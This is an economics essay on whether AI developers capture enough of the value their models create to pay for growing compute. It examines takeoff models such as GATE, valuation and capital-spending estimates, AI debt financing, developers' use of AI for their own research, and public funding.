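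*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) calculates how fast a developer should increase its training compute to maximize profit. Spending on training has been growing about fivefold a year. If chips stopped improving, that would be faster than the profit-maximizing rate even under the paper's most favorable assumptions. The paper does not model takeoff, but its result implies that a takeoff model that extrapolates recent spending could assume investment that developers would have no commercial reason to make.

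### GATE's social planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces fixed growth rates with the choices of an imagined social planner, who divides the world's yearly output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, compute, and research on chips and algorithms. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later years. More compute automates more tasks and raises output, which, according to the model's documentation, makes more resources available to invest in AI.

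This amounts to full capture, both as a source of funds and as an incentive to invest. The planner can draw on all of the world's output, more than $100 trillion a year, which is about 800 times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. The planner also counts every benefit of an investment, including those that would go to users and competitors. The supply of compute limits how much the planner invests, because costs rise steeply when the stock of compute grows quickly and about 30% of the stock wears out each year.

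Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". It thinks the results may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets are competitive. But it warns that the results may have a "substantial upward bias", because companies receive only part of the benefit of their research and so would do less of it than the planner.

To correct for this, users can switch on an "R&D wedge". Without it, the efficiency of chips, H, improves at the rate

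growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

R is yearly research spending, θ is a constant, φ measures how much harder progress becomes as chips improve, and λ measures how strongly spending speeds it up. Software follows the same kind of equation. With the wedge on, the planner makes decisions as if the rate were

θ × H^(−φ) × (R/ξ)^λ

The wedge is ξ. Its default value is 8, so the planner treats each research dollar as if it were worth 12.5 cents, and users can choose values from 2 to 20. (The paper's formula for the return on an extra research dollar seems to omit a factor of 1/ξ. Taken literally, it would make research look more rewarding as the wedge grew, the opposite of what the text describes.)

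A default of 8 is plausible for research in general. Lucking and colleagues estimated a social return about four times the private return, and Jones and Summers put the benefits of research at about 13 times its cost. Nordhaus's 2.2% would imply a wedge of about 45, but his figure leaves out normal returns.

The paper says the wedge lowers research spending and slows the improvement of chips and software. With the default settings, the effect should be smaller than a wedge of 8 suggests, because the default λ of 0.14 gives extra spending strongly diminishing returns. Treating research spending as eight times smaller reduces the growth the planner expects by only 25%. If nothing else about the decision changed, the planner would cut research spending by about 29%, and efficiency would improve only about 5% more slowly. The appendix describes the wedge as a direct cut in research spending,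 but even a cut to one eighth would slow progress by only 25% at first. With λ at 1, the top of GATE's range, the same cut would slow progress by 87.5%.

The wedge also applies only to research, so the planner still counts all the benefits of spending on compute. In GATE's default settings, the world starts by spending $200 billion a year on compute, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion to $10 billion on software research, so compute gets about two thirds of the total.

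### Why a small share can still give the right incentive

There is a good economic reason to treat compute differently from research. Suppose there are ten identical units of compute and ten jobs for them to do. The most valuable job is worth $10 to users, the next $9, and so on down to $1, for a total of $55. If many owners compete, they all charge the same price. That price can't be more than $1, because at a higher price the last job wouldn't be worth doing and one unit would stand idle. At $1 each, the owners earn $10 and users keep $45, so the capture share is 18%.

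Owners still have the right incentive to add compute. The tenth unit does the $1 job that the first nine left undone, so it creates $1 of value, and its owner receives $1. The owner will therefore add the unit only if supplying it costs less than $1, which is also when a social planner would add it. The $45 that users keep comes from jobs the other nine units were already doing, so the owner of the tenth unit does not need any of it as a reward.

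A high capture share can even accompany too little investment. The table shows what happens with fewer units.

| Units of compute | Value created | Price per unit | Owners' revenue | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40 | $6 | $30 | 75% |
| 8 | $52 | $3 | $24 | 46% |
| 10 | $55 | $1 | $10 | 18% |

Suppose each unit of compute costs $1 to supply. Competing owners will supply ten units. A single company that owns all the compute will stop at five, because a sixth would lower the price so much that revenue would stay at $30. That company captures 75% of the value but supplies half as much compute as competing owners would.

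A planner who counts all the value may choose the same amount of compute as a competitive market in which owners capture very little of it, so low capture alone doesn't show that GATE invests too much in compute.

### Where this defense fails

The argument works for a unit of compute because only one customer can use it at a time. Research and training produce knowledge, which competitors can copy or match. Suppose one owner, with a single unit, pays for research that makes all ten jobs worth 10% more. Society gains $5.50 a year. Once the other owners copy the method, the price of a unit rises from $1 to $1.10, so the ten owners gain $1 in total, of which the one who paid for the research gets 10 cents. If the research costs $2 a year, a planner would pay for it, but the owners would not, even acting together.

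Real developers face the same basic problem, but they do better than this because they are much larger, can charge more until rivals catch up, and can win customers from each other.

Much of the spending that GATE counts as compute has this problem too, because it goes to research and training (about half of the total at OpenAI in 2025). GATE's wedge doesn't apply to that compute, so even with the wedge on, the planner counts a training run's full benefit to everyone. The planner also gets more out of training than competing developers would, because the largest training run in GATE determines which tasks AI can do throughout the economy, whereas real developers each pay to train their own models.

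A separate difficulty is that the owners of the ten units have at most $10 to reinvest, not $55. Suppose demand is growing and a new unit, which will last for years, costs $5 to build. Owners who reinvest all their revenue can add two units a year, while a planner who could spend all $55 could add eleven. A shortage would raise the price and give owners more cash, but still less than the planner has. Outside investors could supply the rest if they expected the new units to earn enough. GATE can't show when they would invest, because it has no prices or interest rates.

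The markets for chips and models are also less competitive than in the example. Companies with few rivals might build less than a planner would, like the single owner, or they might build more to beat each other. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out this behavior.

### Which way each model errs

GATE is the only one of these models in which an investor can spend all the value AI creates and has a reason to count all of it when deciding how much to invest. The table compares the models' assumptions and the errors those assumptions are likely to cause.

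| Model | How it sets compute | Assumption about capture | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Fixed growth rates after the wake-up | None, as long as somebody pays | Too fast if developers can't raise the money |
| *GATE* | A planner invests out of world output | Full, with an optional discount on research | Investment too fast, especially in training and research |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | An outside input | None | Too slow if sales pay for extra compute, too fast if developers can't afford the assumed amount |
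| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Constant | None | Too slow if compute grows |
| Cunningham and colleagues, fitted to data | Constant | None | Too slow if sales pay for more compute |
| Cunningham and colleagues, with economic loops | Grows in proportion to output | Constant share | Too fast if the share shrinks |
| *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* | Paid for partly out of profit | Depends on the price of AI's output | Depends on the price assumed |

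Holding compute constant can also make a model too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute. If researchers found past improvements partly because they could run ever larger experiments, the same amount of research might achieve less once compute stopped growing.

With the settings Davidson chose, his model predicts that AI able to do all cognitive tasks will arrive in 2040. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updated settings give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Investors paid for much of the additional compute, so the faster progress is not evidence that developers capture more value than he expected.

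GATE's overall forecasts are not necessarily too fast. The model leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, such as medicine and materials, and Epoch AI says this may make its estimates of economic growth too conservative. If the model included that effect but kept the planner, it would be more likely to predict too fast a takeoff, because the omission would no longer help offset the error from assuming a planner.

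## Compute paid for by investors or justified by developers' own use

Investors, lenders and cloud companies have so far paid for most of the compute that developers use. This suggests compute can keep growing even if developers capture little of the value they create. Developers can also use AI for their own research and keep the benefit without charging anyone.

### What investors need in return

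If an investor who buys a developer's new shares wants a return of 15% a year and receives nothing for ten years, each dollar has to grow to about $4.05. Lenders expect to be paid sooner. A company that borrows $1 billion at 8% and repays it in equal yearly installments over five years owes $250 million a year, starting in the first year. Debt therefore suits cloud companies, which already make large profits, better than it suits developers.

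In the invented example of a self-financing loop, each dollar of compute created $4 of value a year, cost 50 cents to run and lost 20 cents to wear. If an investor pays for the compute and requires a 15% return, the developer needs another 15 cents a year, for a total of 85 cents. That is a capture share of 21.25%, slightly more than the 18.75% it needed to maintain its compute out of its own sales.

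A developer that captures 25% of the value its AI creates could double its compute only every 3.5 years using its own revenue, but investors could fund much faster growth and still make money. At a 15% share, each additional dollar spent on compute would lose money, no matter who paid. Outside capital therefore removes the limit that a developer's revenue places on its growth, but does not lower the share it eventually has to capture.

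Investors may fund a developer that captures too little today if they expect it to capture more later. Others may fund it just because they expect to sell their shares to a more optimistic buyer. Financing can therefore continue for years without much captured revenue, but it can also stop suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI's growth might depart from its trend.

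### The revenue that would justify the valuations

To estimate the revenue that would justify OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations, Peterson treats each valuation as the sum of all the free cash flow the company will ever produce, with later cash counting for less:

valuation = sum over years 1 to 10 of [revenue × cash margin / (1 + r)^year] + value of later years

value of later years = cash flow in year 10 × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^10]

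Here r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is growth after the tenth year, which Peterson sets at 2%. Revenue starts at $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic and grows by a constant percentage. The cash margin rises evenly from −10% to its long-run level. The only unknown is then revenue in year ten.

In the main case, investors require a 15% return and the long-run margin is 25%. OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten, which means growing sales by 49% a year for a decade, and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, which means growing them by 41% a year. If the required return is 10% and the margin is 40%, annual growth of 31% for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic is enough. The table shows the combined revenue the two companies need in these and other cases, and its share of a hypothetical $5 trillion market for AI software and services.

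| Case | Combined revenue in year ten | Share of a $5 trillion market |
|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 25% margin | $2.79 trillion | 55.8% |
| Margin raised to 40% | $1.68 trillion | 33.5% |
| Return lowered to 10% | $1.21 trillion | 24.2% |
| Both changes | $0.73 trillion | 14.7% |
| First case, with half the value of later years | $4.56 trillion | 91.1% |
| First case, with higher valuations | $5.37 trillion | 107.4% |

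The required return matters more than the margin because most of the value lies far in the future. At a required return of 15%, cash flows after year ten add $1.94 to today's valuation for each dollar of cash flow in year ten. At 10%, they add $4.92, about two and a half times as much. Raising the margin from 25% to 40% multiplies cash flow by only 1.6.

A margin of 40% would also be unusually high. Peterson compares the developers with the software company ServiceNow, whose free cash flow was 34.5% of revenue in its 2025 financial year, and with Accenture, whose free cash flow was 15.6% of revenue.

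Recent growth makes the revenue targets easier to reach but barely lowers them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run rates in late 2026, about $50 billion and $80 billion, are roughly twice Peterson's starting figures, but doubling those figures reduces the revenue needed in year ten by only 2% to 3%. Investors have also begun to discuss higher valuations. The last row of the table uses $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, and at those valuations the two companies would need more revenue than the whole hypothetical market. For comparison, Gartner forecasts about $1 trillion of spending on AI software and services in 2026.

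Subscriptions could supply only a small part of such revenue. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in about $53 billion a year. In the main case, OpenAI would have to earn the other $1.27 trillion from customers who pay based on usage.

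Developers could meet these targets with a low capture share if AI creates enough value. If they captured 5% to 15% of that value, roughly the range for American consumers, AI would need to create $19 trillion to $56 trillion of value a year for them to earn $2.79 trillion in revenue, or $5 trillion to $15 trillion for the easier target of $733 billion. World output is a little over $100 trillion, so at the higher target investors are betting that AI will do a large part of the world's work, that developers will capture a much higher share than consumer surveys suggest, or some combination of the two.

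A developer with a high valuation receives cash only for the new shares it sells. The two funding rounds that Peterson studies valued the companies at a combined $1.8 trillion but raised $187 billion, including money that investors had only committed. That would buy about four gigawatts of compute at $47 billion per gigawatt. Peterson also cautions that the valuations may overstate what investors think the companies are worth, because they value every share at the price of the newest ones, which often carry special protections.

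### What the spending of cloud companies implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from spending on data centers instead of share prices. Capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The paper, published in June, put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, although no company had given formal guidance for 2027. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to make sense, assuming that the companies are not wasting their shareholders' money.

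In their model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to productivity. If AI becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as many data centers. They assume that a quarter of this capital wears out each year. Investment of $155 billion in 2022 would then have just maintained a stock worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the companies' investment has to replace the wear on the old stock in the first year, raise the stock to its new level, and replace the wear on the larger stock for three more years. If x is the factor by which productivity rises,

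total investment = 620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × x]

Total investment over the four years is $2,452 billion, which gives x = 2.7. The required return of 15% does not affect x because it is the same before and after the jump.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. AI adds about 5% to US output by 2030 with no further jump, 20% with one more and 58% with two. Only the first jump comes from the investment data. They assumed the 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

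The factor of 2.7 measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built far ahead of demand. Competition could also cause overinvestment even if everyone is right about the technology. If five companies each build enough data centers for 40% of the market, together they build twice as much as it needs. As a check, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the implied jump is large for every company, but this check doesn't test whether the companies' plans are compatible.

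The model also assumes that the companies that invest receive everything the AI sector produces, so their spending is evidence of how much they expect to earn, and any consumer surplus would be additional. Those expectations are high. In the model, the sector's yearly output rises by nearly $1.5 trillion, from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion at the end of 2027. By comparison, customers outside China spent about $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The comparison is rough because AI also raises the companies' income from advertising and other older businesses.

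This evidence also depends partly on the developers' own promises. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic will use seven gigawatts of Amazon's chips. The developers can meet those commitments only if their revenue grows very fast or investors keep funding them.

### Debt and circular financing

Cloud companies have mostly paid for data centers out of profits from their other businesses, but those profits are no longer enough to fund much faster growth. Epoch AI noted in May that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year and already took most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion.

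They have therefore turned to borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Including chip makers and data center operators, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that by October 1 the Bank had already counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year, a figure that presumably covers more kinds of borrowers and loans.

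Much more debt may follow. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that about half of this would come from outside the AI companies, mostly as debt. Some of the spending is already hard to avoid because of commitments such as Anthropic's $895 billion of purchases and leases.

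Suppliers also invest in the developers that buy from them. Peterson notes that $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May came from large cloud companies, which had promised it earlier. Developers can also invest in their suppliers. OpenAI and the investment company SoftBank each agreed to put $500 million into SB Energy, which builds data centers and leases them to OpenAI.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is now more likely to spread to others. For example, a cloud company might borrow to build a data center, rent it to a developer and also own shares in that developer. If the developer's revenue disappoints, the cloud company may lose rent and its shares in the developer may fall in value, but it still has to repay the loan. The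 developer would then find it harder to obtain compute when it was also less able to pay for it.

The Bank also reports that investors' expectations for AI companies' earnings have swung repeatedly since July. It credits the investments with supporting global growth and does not say that they will fail.

### Developers' use of AI for their own research

When a developer uses its own model for research, it captures effectively 100% of the benefit, since nobody else receives the result unless the developer sells it or rivals copy it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

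In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Better code for running models would cut OpenAI's running costs most directly.

A developer's own use of AI does not bring in money by itself. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to use its own models, but its research agents occupy chips. Running them costs little more than electricity if the chips would otherwise be idle, but if customers are waiting for capacity, OpenAI gives up the revenue it could have earned from them. Developers also have to pay chip makers and landlords in cash, which research results don't directly provide.

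Research results can still lead to more compute in several ways. They can reduce the cost of running models, as in the 20% saving that OpenAI attributed partly to one of its own models. A 20% saving on the roughly $8.8 billion that OpenAI spent running its models in 2025 would be about $1.8 billion a year. At 2025 prices, that would rent 0.14 gigawatts of compute for a year or buy 0.04 gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of that year. Research can also produce a model that customers pay more for, but the developer still has to capture that value as revenue. Impressive results can also attract more money from investors, but this again depends on future revenue.

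Capturing only a small share of AI's value as revenue would matter little if better algorithms kept getting more out of existing chips, as in the takeoff models that hold compute constant.

### Research or broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research will matter this much. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They oppose the view that AI will first speed up its own development and only then transform industry. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a critical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this view as the standard narrative.

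Erdil and Barnett first argue that a company that could automate any job would find far more paying work outside research. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth, to private and public research. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Most of the benefit of research also goes to people outside the company that does it, which further reduces what customers would pay to automate it.

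They also think research is hard to automate. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The other eight required laboratory work, coordination with colleagues or long projects. By the time AI could do all of this, they argue, it could do most other jobs too.

Events since then have partly contradicted this second argument. Agents can now do hours of AI research without help, but they handle less than a tenth of activity in nearly all business functions other than coding. AI research seems easier to automate than much ordinary work, perhaps because it is done almost entirely on computers. This evidence applies less to medicine and other fields that need laboratories.

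The argument about capture is also weaker for a developer's own research. An AI company that sells research help to a drug maker competes for a small part of the benefit, most of which goes to others. If it improves its own model instead, the improvement can give it an advantage in everything it sells until rivals catch up.

Much then depends on whether AI research can speed up without more compute. If the work of researchers were the only thing that mattered, Erdil and Barnett would consider a self-sustaining acceleration in software about as likely as not. But researchers also need compute to run experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, progress eventually depends on the scarcer input. Suppose that research labor and compute start out equally important and that AI provides unlimited labor while compute stays fixed.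 In a standard production function, research then speeds up by at most

highest speedup = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest speedup with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and equipment in US manufacturing. They think a value like that would end an acceleration in software before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and the table shows how much the result depends on this number. They also note that AI software has improved unusually fast, by a factor of three to four a year, while the compute for experiments has grown at about the same rate. This suggests that experiments matter, but it does not show to what extent additional labor could replace them.

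Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. In their growth model, AI gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks people still do limit how fast output grows. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

Those who expect a faster takeoff can reply that better algorithms let developers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm trains the same model with half the compute, a developer can run twice as many experiments of that kind. How much this helps depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test their ideas on the largest models.

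If Erdil and Barnett are right, developers have to sell AI to the rest of the economy to keep growing, so the share of value that developers capture matters a great deal. If research can instead accelerate on existing chips, a developer needs outside money only until it has enough chips. OpenAI's figures do not yet show which is true, because they measure how many tasks agents complete, and the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit progress.

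### Whether users' savings can come back as investment

Some of the value that developers fail to capture could return to them as investment. In the invented example of a contract review, the client saved $300 and the developer had $5 left for compute. If clients invested 1.7% of such savings in AI companies, they would double the money developers have for compute.

Most consumer surplus isn't available to invest. Someone who gets $100 worth of enjoyment from a free chatbot has no extra cash. The client in the example does have an extra $300, but the lawyers lose that income. Total income, and so the amount people can save, rises only when the lawyers use the freed time for other paid work.

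Savers also want a return, and developers have to pay it out of captured revenue. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require 15% a year after inflation and cite a range of 10% to 25%. In the self-financing loop example, increasing the required return from 10% to 25% raises the break-even capture share only from 20% to 23.75%, because most of the revenue goes to running costs and replacing old chips. A larger supply of savings, by lowering the required return, would therefore do little to make compute worthwhile for a developer with a very low capture share. It would do much more to raise share prices, because Peterson's calculation depends heavily on the required return.

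Capital could even become more expensive as AI succeeds. People who expect to be richer in the future have less reason to save. AI companies' profits would also be highest when everyone was already rich and needed the money least, so investors would want a higher return for holding their shares. In Wachter and Wachter's calculations for moderately cautious investors, the interest rate on safe assets rises by half a percentage point and the extra return on risky assets rises by about three points. These figures assume that AI already dominates the economy. If AI remains as small as it would be without a second jump in productivity, both effects are below a fifth of a point. The Bank of England thinks AI's demand for capital may already be pushing up real interest rates around the world.

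### Suppliers' profits and public money

Suppliers can return some of the value they capture to developers through vendor finance, in which a seller funds its customer's purchases. Suppose a chip designer with a gross margin of 75% buys $10 billion of a developer's new shares, and the developer spends the money on the designer's chips. The chips cost the designer $2.5 billion to make. If it could not have sold them to anyone else, it has in effect paid $2.5 billion for the shares. If the designer requires a 15% annual return and the shares pay no dividends, they need to be worth only about $10 billion in ten years.

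When chips are scarce, the designer gives up the $10 billion in cash that another customer would have paid, so the shares must be worth $40 billion in ten years to justify the deal. Vendor finance is therefore cheapest when suppliers have spare capacity, which few had in 2026. It also makes the supplier more dependent on the developer, because if the developer fails, the supplier loses both an investment and a customer.

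Among these investors, only governments could sensibly pay for compute even if developers captured very little of the value. A government can count its citizens' gains as a benefit, as the planner in *GATE* does, and can recover part of them through taxes. In the example with $4 of value per dollar of compute, a developer with a 5% capture share earns 20 cents a year, while running costs and wear come to 70 cents. A government that borrows at a real interest rate of 3% needs another 3 cents, so it is 53 cents short. If it collects a quarter of any additional income in tax, it breaks even when about 56% of the remaining $3.80 becomes taxable income. Free chatbots and cheaper reviews would not count as taxable income until people earned more as a result.

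Many governments have little room to borrow such sums. The Bank of England reports that public debt is rising relative to output around the world, and government bond yields in several advanced economies are near their highest in almost two decades. Strong growth from AI would help. Wachter and Wachter estimate that an extra two percentage points of growth a year would, over 30 years, leave US public debt at about 65% of output instead of about 120%. But a government that wanted to pay for compute would have to borrow before it knew whether that growth would come.
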